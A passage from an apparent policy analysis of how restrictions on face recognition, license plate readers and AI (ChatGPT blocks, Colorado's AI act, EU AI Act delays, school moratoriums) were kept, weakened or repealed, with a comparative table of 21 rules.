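Two weeks later the council voted 6–0 to add more limits, prohibiting face recognition in investigations of abortion or consensual sex and requiring quarterly reports on its use. The sponsors had also wanted a judge to approve each search, but dropped that requirement after the judges objected that they didn't know enough about the technology (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022). By the definitions used here, New Orleans weakened its ban rather than repealing it.

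### Fear of crime and the benefit of the tool

Residents' experience of benefiting from face recognition can't explain why the council changed its mind. They noticed the murders, but they could hardly have noticed the technology helping them, because officials had denied before the ban that police used it at all. For the same reason, they couldn't miss it afterwards.

The police had little evidence for their claim that the tool would help. When Lesli Harris, who voted against lifting the ban, questioned a police sergeant at the July meeting, the sergeant couldn't tell her how often officers had used face recognition before the ban or what had come of it. "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works," Harris said. The ACLU of Louisiana's *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* says the ordinance's sponsors had also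 admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence. Cantrell nevertheless called the vote a "tremendous stride towards greater public safety" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

The reports the council required show that the police got little from the searches it had allowed. Between October 2022 and July 2023, the department used face recognition 13 times and made no arrests as a result, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The software suggested a name in five cases, and two of those were bad matches. ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that a federal audit of all of 2023 found 19 requests and one useful match. According to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association, Politico reviewed nearly a year of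 requests and found that most had failed to identify anyone and nearly all concerned Black people, though none had led to a false arrest.

These figures show that the official program was close to useless, but they do not show that face recognition itself is useless. With fewer than two searches a month, the program could hardly have changed the city's murder rate even if every search had succeeded. Counts of matches and arrests also cannot show whether a tool deters crime.

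### How police followed the 2022 rule

The police had also been getting matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that runs about 5,000 cameras on homes, churches and businesses in New Orleans. About 200 of the cameras can recognize faces. When one of these detected a wanted person, the network sent officers a live alert with the location. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reported that police had secretly relied on this technology for two years, something no major American city was known to have done before.

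The Post wrote that the practice may have broken city rules. But the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live face recognition by a third party, and EPIC, a privacy group that had lobbied to keep the original ban, calls the practice a clear violation in *Project Dystopia*. On their reading, the 2022 limits were still law but had not restrained the police much.

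A new superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 and then asked the council to authorize them. "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert," she told a committee, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Most of the people who had seen that benefit were police officers. But Kirkpatrick had stronger examples to cite than Ferguson had in 2022. The city had suffered a terrorist attack on New Year's Day, ten inmates had escaped from its jail in May, and she said face recognition had helped identify one of the escapees.

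The council repeatedly postponed the proposal she wanted, and in August 2025 one of its two sponsors, Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it. His campaign said the ordinance and a new state law on immigration enforcement both needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The law threatened police with criminal charges for refusing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so advocates told Bolts that the city might be building a tool for deportations. Murders had also fallen well below their 2022 level by then, which made it easier to wait.

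Project NOLA told Axios that September that it was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, which the city's ordinance doesn't bind. The city has since become warier of new technology. In August 2026, though short of money, it declined to apply for a $300 million federal grant program that funds police technology in cities that cooperate with deportations (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*). By then the mayor was Helena Moreno, who had sponsored the 2022 limits as a council member.

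### Virginia and California

Virginia's ban on face recognition by local police took effect in July 2021 and lasted a year. Unlike residents of New Orleans, its opponents could point to something they had lost. Police around Washington, D.C., had used a system hosted in northern Virginia more than 14,000 times since 2017, according to the trade magazine SDM. The system's defenders credited it with helping to clear an innocent man and to identify someone who had assaulted an officer. These selected successes are not evidence about crime rates, but they gave legislators concrete examples. Detectives felt the loss and could explain it to legislators through their departments.

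Virginia also weakened its restrictions, letting local police use face recognition from July 2022 under conditions, some of them strict. The software must be at least 98 percent accurate in federal tests, and police can't cite a match as grounds for a warrant. Dave attributes the wider comeback of face recognition that year to rising crime and increased lobbying by its developers. Even Vermont, which had a nearly complete ban on police use, made an exception in 2021 for investigating sex crimes against children.

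California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022 under a sunset clause, so no one had to repeal it. Supporters had expected to make it permanent easily, but their bill failed in the state senate in February 2022, when homicides were up and videos of shoplifting were spreading online.

The moratorium's supporters also split. In 2023, Phil Ting, an assemblyman who had sponsored it, proposed a bill to let police use face recognition under certain rules. The ACLU, previously his ally, backed a rival bill to ban the technology in body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

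### Why other bans lasted

San Francisco kept its ban on police use of face recognition, although its voters loosened other limits on the police. In March 2024 they passed Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets police try a new surveillance technology for a year before asking the Board of Supervisors to approve it. This weakened the city's surveillance ordinance, but a Washington Post review that spring still listed San Francisco and Austin among the largest cities where police could not use face recognition. Boston; Portland, Oregon; and Jackson, Mississippi, which all adopted bans in 2020, also still had them in 2024.

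Rising crime alone doesn't explain why New Orleans reversed its ban while these cities kept theirs. Portland had a record number of homicides in 2021 and even more in 2022, yet it kept its ban. Rising crime may still have been necessary for the reversal in New Orleans.

The wording of the bans may matter more, because some of them restrict the police very little. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) found that police in Madison, Wisconsin, could use matches supplied by businesses, and police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could use matches from other police agencies. Before Alameda, California, passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that the software might still be available in a crime spree that involved the FBI. Officers who can get a match from someone else have less reason to fight a ban. The digital rights group EFF advises cities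 to prohibit their agencies from running face recognition software and from using information obtained with it.

The Post found that police in Austin and San Francisco had also repeatedly asked neighboring departments to run photos for them, despite the bans in their own cities. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since 2019, and none produced a match. So the city's ban may have survived partly because officers could get around it, and partly because they lost little when they couldn't.

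New Orleans had closed off the easiest of these routes by prohibiting its police from requesting a match. The ban took away access the police had been using, so they had a strong reason to want it back. Developers were lobbying nationally, but in New Orleans the documented pressure to restore access came from the police, the mayor and local civic and business groups.

This evidence is suggestive at best. There are only a few reversals to compare, and New Orleans had a severe crime wave, a strict ban, a determined police department and a sympathetic mayor, whose effects are hard to separate. If the wording of the bans did affect which ones survived, counting the surviving bans will overstate how much restraint remains, because the weakest bans will have lasted longest.

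### Cities that gave up license plate readers

Since 2025, many cities have gotten rid of automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars and record their plates so that police can search for where a car has been. Many of these cities had used cameras from Flock Safety, the leading supplier, for years before giving them up.

The nonprofit Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026, including 90 in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The group campaigns against surveillance, and its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that cities didn't renew. In July, the ACLU gave a lower figure of more than 55 localities in the previous year, according to Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI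 Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). Even the higher count is only about 4 percent of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock said used its technology in 2025, though the sudden increase in August is still notable.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | In July, police declined to renew their contract | Who owns the data, and privacy |
| Texas | In August, the governor stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras | Misuse of the data by police officers |
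| Florida | In August, the transportation department barred plate readers from state highways | Drivers' privacy |
| San Diego | In November, the city council ended the use of plate readers | Police misuse, fear of immigration enforcement and lost trust |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | In November, the city council banned Flock cameras | Privacy |

The opposition crosses party lines, since the governors of Texas and Florida are Republicans and immigration enforcement mostly worries Democrats. Much of it followed reports of abuse or error. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges of misusing Flock information. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles audit alleged police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

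San Diego shows how quickly support for license plate readers can disappear. The council approved them in 2023 and voted to keep them in June 2026. In October, Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support because residents feared that immigration agents were using them. Mayor Todd Gloria still said that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals. On November 12, news broke that the police had allegedly used them to track one of their own officers and a civilian during an internal investigation. Four days later the council voted 7–0 to end the program, and Gloria promised to turn the cameras off within 24 hours, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

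The council could act so quickly because San Diego's surveillance ordinance requires it to review every such technology once a year. The council president only had to move the review up from December. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts that the city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on cameras in streetlights, and that public opposition ended that project too.

The New Orleans council gave the police a surveillance tool after a rise in murders made people more afraid of criminals. In San Diego, a scandal and the fear of deportations made people more afraid of those who held the data, and the council took plate readers away from the police. Officials in both cities had only the police's assurances to weigh against those fears. Raul Campillo, a San Diego councilman, withdrew his support for plate readers in the same statement that called them a "proven tool" for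 solving serious crimes. Someone who gets a stolen car back may be grateful for the cameras, but most people notice no change in their lives when a city switches them off.

Most of these decisions are not restrictions as defined here, because a city that ends a contract can sign another. Los Angeles was still negotiating with Flock in September. Tempe, Arizona, shut off its 33 license plate readers in August and said it wouldn't hire another company, but *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) points out that Flock has competitors. An ordinance is harder to undo than a canceled contract. New Bedford's council voted 8–3 to override the mayor's veto and ban the city's cameras, which had been off since August, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Providence's council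 passed a similar ban on December 3, and its mayor has promised a veto.

None of the new bans has yet been tested by a rise in crime. New Orleans banned face recognition after a period of unusually few murders and kept the ban for 19 months.

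## What has happened to AI restrictions so far

The best-known early blocks on ChatGPT ended much sooner than New Orleans's ban on face recognition. New York City's schools lifted their block after about four months, and Italy allowed the chatbot again after four weeks. Most AI rules are so new that we can observe only their first year or two, often before any of their requirements took effect.

### New York's schools change course twice

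Officials in New York City blocked ChatGPT in schools in January 2023 because they feared that pupils would cheat. They added it to a list of restricted websites that already included Netflix and YouTube, according to *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023).

In May, Chancellor David Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the district to overlook how generative AI could help students and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand the technology in their working lives. District leaders had also seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to plan lessons and to explore its ethics and accuracy. Experience of the technology's benefits probably contributed to the reversal, but the documented benefits went to a few teachers, and Klein mentions no campaign by pupils or parents. Klein also asked whether the district would keep restricting ChatGPT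 in some form and got no answer, so the block may not have ended as completely as the chancellor's article suggested.

Three years later, the district tried to write a permissive policy and failed. Its March 2026 draft used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk, and put almost everything pupils might do in yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. After an intense backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", as Mills Rodrigo reports. On September 2 the city announced its one-year moratorium instead.

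The official reasons had changed since 2023. Mayor Mamdani said that children needed teachers and human connection, and New York City Public Schools warned that generative AI could help students skip thinking they needed to do themselves. More accurate chatbots could leave students even less thinking to do, so improvements in AI won't necessarily weaken the case for the ban.

The exceptions cover many of the people who might otherwise have fought the moratorium, including pupils who have disabilities or are learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students can also join one of five pilots, most of which involve less than an hour of AI a week. The moratorium applies to nearly 600,000 younger pupils. If they make up two-thirds of enrollment, the pilots are open to at most about one in six high school students. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade or make decisions about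 students.

Even the local technology industry responded politely to the policy. The president of Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, credited the city with listening to all sides, recommended more access for high school students, and joined the task force that will help decide what comes next. This statement appeared in the New York City Mayor's Office's own announcement, which would be expected to leave out harsher reactions.

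A panel of students, parents, teachers and others will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, shortly before the moratorium runs out. A coalition of teachers, parents and students launched in the fall of 2025 and wants to extend the restrictions in high schools. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to any attempt to loosen the rules.

Los Angeles followed nearly the same path. It blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and by August 2023 its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. Its moratorium, announced on the same day as New York's, also covers high school students. The announcement surprised even some district officials, and parents who had come to a meeting to demand restrictions rewrote their speeches to express thanks instead.

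### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT was much closer to a ride-hailing ban, because it took a popular service away from adults across the country. ChatGPT became unavailable on April 1, 2023, after the data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with the rest of the European Union in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italy's search index was 52 points higher than expected without the block, on a 100-point scale. Over the week it averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which disguise a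 connection to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the block ended. The searches don't prove that anyone got around the block, but their timing leaves little doubt that people wanted to.

It's less clear how much they lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their first estimates of programmers' output with a later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. After the block, experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, with a small drop on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became roughly 10 percent more likely to produce anything on a given day, at least for the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. *Beyond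 Code* instead estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. The two studies measured output differently, and both understate the effect of losing AI altogether, since programmers could use a VPN or other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot.

Some developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. If Kreitmeir and Raschky's later results are right, a few of them may have been working slightly better without the tool. This hardly matters politically, because people defend a tool they believe helps them.

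Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the Garante's decision to block ChatGPT "hypocritical" and said it was unacceptable for Italians to need a VPN to use it, according to Neowin's *Italian deputy Prime Minister calls ChatGPT block excessive*. But the Garante is independent, so Salvini could not overrule it as Indonesia's president had overruled a minister on motorcycle taxis.

On April 12, the regulator published its terms in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users to declare that they were over 18. It also had to run a publicity campaign by mid-May and introduce proper age verification by the end of September. Fortune (2023) reported that the service returned on April 28, after OpenAI said it had met the conditions due that month.

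This weakened the restriction, since lighter conditions replaced a block. Public anger may have made the Garante quicker to offer terms, but the regulator still got most of what it had asked for, and the remaining rules required little more than a few clicks from users. Users had no part in the case that overturned a later penalty. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, mostly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land.

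### Colorado replaces a law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI act lost its main duties before they took effect. Soon after signing the act, Governor Polis formed a working group to revise it. The legislature failed to agree on amendments in its regular 2025 session. In August, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the act, publicly called it "really problematic", according to Rocky Mountain Voice. In a special session that month, legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, without changing the duties.

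The governor's group published a draft replacement on March 17, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech. The lawsuit probably added urgency to the rewrite but can't have started it, because the draft came first. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The department argued that a duty to prevent discrimination would push companies to adjust their systems by race, which would itself be discriminatory.

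Weiser then agreed to temporarily hold off enforcing the act, and a judge made the agreement a court order on April 27. Two and a half weeks later, Polis signed the replacement. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the original statute was only weeks from taking effect.

These are the main changes, drawing on the law firms' summaries and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026):

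| Dropped | Kept in some form |
|---|---|
| The duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice that software is helping to make an important decision |
| Risk-management programs | An explanation after a bad outcome |
| Impact assessments | The right to correct wrong personal data |
| Reports to the attorney general | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

The new act also exempts many healthcare organizations from most of its requirements and treats insurers as generally compliant if they follow Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms. EPIC, which wanted to keep the stronger law, objects that these exemptions cover many of the businesses most likely to use such software, and that people can't sue a company that violates their rights.

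Users' frustration can't explain why Colorado's legislature removed the 2024 act's duties, because those duties had never made a loan applicant wait longer or pay more. The documented pressure came from companies, the governor and the attorney general, and the Justice Department joined late. The act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had also come to support the change. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he said at the signing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

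The act was also repealed before anyone had benefited from it, so it lacked the defenders it might have gained through policy feedback.

The replacement may also go unenforced at first. The judge's order covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in that session. It bars Weiser from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI can wait to make that request until 28 days after the attorney general finishes the detailed rules. By mid-November, the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request. Unless the court rules quickly or changes the order, companies could break the new act in January 2027 without risking a state penalty.

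### The EU postpones its most demanding duties

The European Union made a similar change on a much larger scale. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law took effect on July 27, six days before that date.

High-risk AI systems used on their own now have until December 2, 2027, to meet the EU AI Act's rules for such systems, and those built into products such as toys and medical devices have until August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley puts these delays at 16 and 12 months. EU lawmakers also stopped applying the act directly to most machinery and softened the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI. But they rejected a proposal to let companies skip registration if they judged their own systems not to be high-risk.

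Many other duties stayed on schedule. The act's original bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. From August 2026, companies had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot.

Companies and some governments had pressed for the delay. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Lufthansa asked the EU for a two-year pause in the rules, warning that Europe could fall behind in AI, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Until then, most of the lobbying had come from large American technology companies, heise online reported in *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Poland had raised the idea of a pause in June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP, a professional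 association for privacy specialists. The European Commission at first refused to move the dates, but in November it proposed a delay.

The companies reasonably complained that the technical standards they were supposed to use to show compliance were not ready. Some delay might have happened even without much lobbying. But the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the change as a way to make Europe more competitive, which has little to do with missing standards.

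As in Colorado, the duties were postponed before the public could have felt any burden from them. A company might have held back a product because it expected compliance to be expensive, but the executives argued mainly about investment and competition, not about customers who had lost a service.

The same law bans companies, from December 2, 2026, from offering AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or that lack adequate safeguards against doing so. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualized images of real people. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, promoted the ban alongside the delay when it gave its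 final approval. The law gave businesses more time to meet duties that most people had never heard of, while adding a ban in response to a visible harm.

### Federal attempts to override the states

State AI laws have so far survived a long campaign in Washington to block them. The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. EPIC says the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of legislators and public interest groups. Weiser opposed it even though he thought Colorado's own law was badly written, while Polis supported it.

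President Trump then tried to challenge state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to contest them, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for federal legislation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI act. A department official said the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports.

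An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend. Colorado's history suggests that the expense matters most when state officials already dislike the law. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced another proposal against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

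By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, though a single vote could change this. The three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The states' success is little evidence of how users affect restrictions, because the disagreement was mostly between officials and companies that wanted one national policy and officials who wanted to keep their own powers.

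### New rules, mostly for companies

While Colorado and the EU cut back their rules, other governments added some. California's law on advanced models has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident there, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring independent audits. None of these laws removes anyone's access to a chatbot, and the duties in New York and Illinois have not begun.

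California and New York also regulated companion chatbots in 2025. Companies must remind users that they aren't talking to a person, and must have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Users will notice the reminders, so these laws are a small test of whether people object to a warning they see repeatedly. But the reminders are far less of a burden than the 1974 seat-belt interlock, because users can ignore them and keep chatting.

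Minnesota's ban on nudification software, which does take a tool away from its users, came into force on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days earlier on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge refused to block the law, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after its passage, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor. xAI has appealed, and the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. But a benefit can help build political opposition to a ban only if people are willing to admit to it, and few are likely to campaign openly for the right to undress strangers with software.

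In November's local votes on data centers, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). If the rejected projects ever make chatbots slower or more expensive, users will not be able to trace the change to a particular town.

These additions make it hard to argue that rising use has turned governments against restricting AI in general. But they don't cancel out the rollbacks. A new reporting duty in California doesn't help a job applicant in Colorado, and some of the new laws may be weakened before their duties begin.

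### When companies withdrew the product

Users have shown the clearest anger over losing an AI product when companies, rather than governments, took it away. In February 2023 Replika, an app whose users talk to an AI companion, stopped its characters from doing erotic role-play. Users protested that a partner or friend had suddenly become cold, and some were so distressed that moderators of an online forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

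That same February, the Garante had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of risks to children and vulnerable people, but users were mostly angry at the company. This shows how a regulator can escape blame when people lose something they value, although the order covered only Italy and it's uncertain how much it influenced the change.

OpenAI met a similar reaction on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model whose warm manner many people had grown attached to. Within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, this time despite renewed protests from users. It said only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

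These protests are strong evidence of loss aversion. In the GPT-4o case, people objected even though OpenAI had replaced the model with one it considered better. If a law had forced the change, some of them would surely have written to their legislators.

The protests worked quickly because a company can restore a product in days and may lose subscribers if it doesn't. A legislature can rarely move that fast, and it also hears from people who never used the product. OpenAI's second withdrawal suggests that even a company can ignore very attached users once there are few of them. Legislators would find it even easier to ignore such a small group, unless its members were unusually well organized.

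### The record up to December 2026

The table covers only prominent rules, so it can't show how often AI restrictions are lifted. The answers in the last column are about how each rule affects people's own use of AI, not its costs to companies.

| Rule | Date of main change | Outcome so far | Who drove it | Had ordinary users felt its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York schools' block on ChatGPT | May 2023 | Repealed, though some limits may have remained | The chancellor, after seeing teachers use it | Some pupils and teachers, at school |
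| Italy's block on ChatGPT | April 2023 | Weakened: conditions instead of a block | The regulator and OpenAI | Yes, though many looked for a way around it |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | May 2026 | Weakened before it took effect | Companies, the governor and the attorney general | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | July 2026 | Weakened: postponed 12 to 16 months | Companies and some member states | No |
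| State AI laws in general | 2025–2026 | No federal law overriding them | The White House and allies in Congress, against state officials of both parties | Rarely |
| New York and Los Angeles school moratoriums | September 2026 | Restored, for one year | Parents and teachers | Pupils, at school |
| State laws on advanced models | 2025–2026 | Kept, with some duties still to begin | State legislatures | No |
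| Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York | 2025 | Kept | State legislatures | Slightly, through repeated reminders |
| Nudification bans in Minnesota and the EU | August and December 2026 | Kept; xAI is appealing in Minnesota | Legislators, in the EU after the Grok scandal | Only people who used such tools |
| Local limits on data centers | November 2026 | Added in nearly every town that voted | Residents | No |

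## Which features went with repeal

Colorado's legislature weakened the state's AI act before any loan applicant had felt its effects, whereas Congress ended the seat-belt interlock because drivers noticed it every time they started the car. Legislatures can evidently undo rules for very different reasons, but comparing many rules may show whether some features are more common among those that were repealed or weakened than among those that lasted.

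The comparison covers 21 rules from the historical cases and the AI record. Thirteen *fell*, meaning that they were repealed, weakened, overridden or allowed to expire. The other eight are still in force. The comparison leaves out rules from 2026, such as the school moratoriums and California's freeway ban, because their opponents have had little time to undo them.

Each rule gets a yes, partly or no on eight features:

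- *In use:* the rule took away something people were already using.
- *Cost felt:* users often noticed what the rule cost them.
- *Votes:* those users could vote for the people who decided the rule's fate. "Partly" means that appointed officials had a large say or that few of the voters were users.
- *Organized:* a company or trade body organized the users. "Partly" means that it fought the rule without them, or that someone else did the organizing, such as a motorcyclists' association or a radio host.
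- *Override:* a higher government or a court had a clear way to override the rule, whether or not it did so.
- *Lighter rule:* officials had a less demanding rule they could adopt instead.
- *End date:* the rule would end on a set date unless someone renewed it.
- *Crisis:* a crisis changed the public mood, in either direction.

"Users" are the people who would otherwise have used the technology. For face recognition they are the police, and for duties on companies they are the companies' customers.

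| Rule | Outcome | In use | Cost felt | Votes | Organized | Override | Lighter rule | End date | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | Repealed | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Massachusetts belt law, 1985 | Repealed | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| State helmet laws, after 1976 | Mostly weakened | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
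| Indonesia's motorcycle-taxi ban, 2015 | Repealed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Austin's fingerprint checks | Overridden | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US ban on commercial drones, 2007 | Weakened | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sweden's camera-drone permits, 2016 | Repealed for private users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
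| New Orleans face recognition ban, 2020 | Weakened | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's body-camera moratorium | Expired | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York schools' ChatGPT block, 2023 | Repealed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023 | Weakened | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
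| Colorado's AI act, 2024 | Weakened | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, 2024 | Weakened | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Massachusetts belt law, 1994 | Kept | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| New York's ride-hailing cap, 2018 | Kept | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's ban on Tada, 2020 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
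| Florida's ban on Chinese police drones, 2023 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| US listing of foreign drones, 2025 | Kept, with exemptions | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| US registration of hobby drones, 2015 | Restored | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| San Francisco's face recognition ban, 2019 | Kept | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
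| California's law on advanced AI, 2025 | Kept | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

### What separates the two groups

| Feature | "Yes" among the 13 rules that fell | "Yes" among the 8 that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter rule | 9 (69%) | 3 (38%) |
| Cost felt | 6 (46%) | 2 (25%) |
| Organized | 3 (23%) | 1 (13%) |
| In use | 4 (31%) | 2 (25%) |
| Crisis | 2 (15%) | 1 (13%) |
| End date | 1 (8%) | 1 (13%) |
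| Override | 9 (69%) | 6 (75%) |
| Votes | 7 (54%) | 5 (63%) |

Repealed restrictions differed most from the others in whether a lighter rule was available. This makes sense because a lighter rule lets officials give opponents much of what they want without admitting that the original worry was baseless.

Rules whose burden users often noticed were also more likely to be repealed. The two Massachusetts seat belt laws are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, since they score the same on every feature except this one. More drivers wore belts out of habit by the second vote, but the second law also came with a promise of cheaper insurance, which none of the eight features covers.

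Rules that took away something already in use were repealed at nearly the same rate as other rules. If restrictions erode as people benefit, those rules should have been repealed much more often. South Korea and Florida kept rules that took away services and equipment people relied on, while Colorado and the EU weakened duties that had taken nothing away from users.

Opponents could usually appeal to a higher authority, whether or not the rule fell. New York State could have overridden the city's ride-hailing cap, as Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint checks, but it didn't. The outcome depends on whether the higher authority wants to act, which is obvious afterwards but much harder to judge beforehand, although pending bills and lawsuits give some indication.

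A crisis can weaken or strengthen support for a restriction. Murders turned New Orleans against its ban, while the deaths of taxi drivers helped New York's cap pass. California's moratorium lapsed on its end date, but New York made its one-year cap permanent, so an end date doesn't determine whether a restriction lasts.

The scoring also omits whether anyone gains from the rule and will defend it, which may matter more than most of these features. Taxi drivers defended South Korea's ban, and license holders defend New York's cap.

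### Why this is weak evidence

With 21 rules, chance could easily produce these differences. If chance alone decided which 13 rules were repealed, gaps at least this large would appear about 17 percent of the time for lighter rules and about 31 percent of the time for felt cost. Comparing eight features would probably turn up one or two such gaps by chance.

The result also depends heavily on two debatable scores. Florida could have let police keep the drones they already owned, and the federal government had already exempted some foreign drones from its listing. Both rules scored "partly" for having a lighter alternative. If they scored "yes" instead, the share of lasting rules with a lighter alternative would rise from 38 to 63 percent, and the gap would almost disappear.

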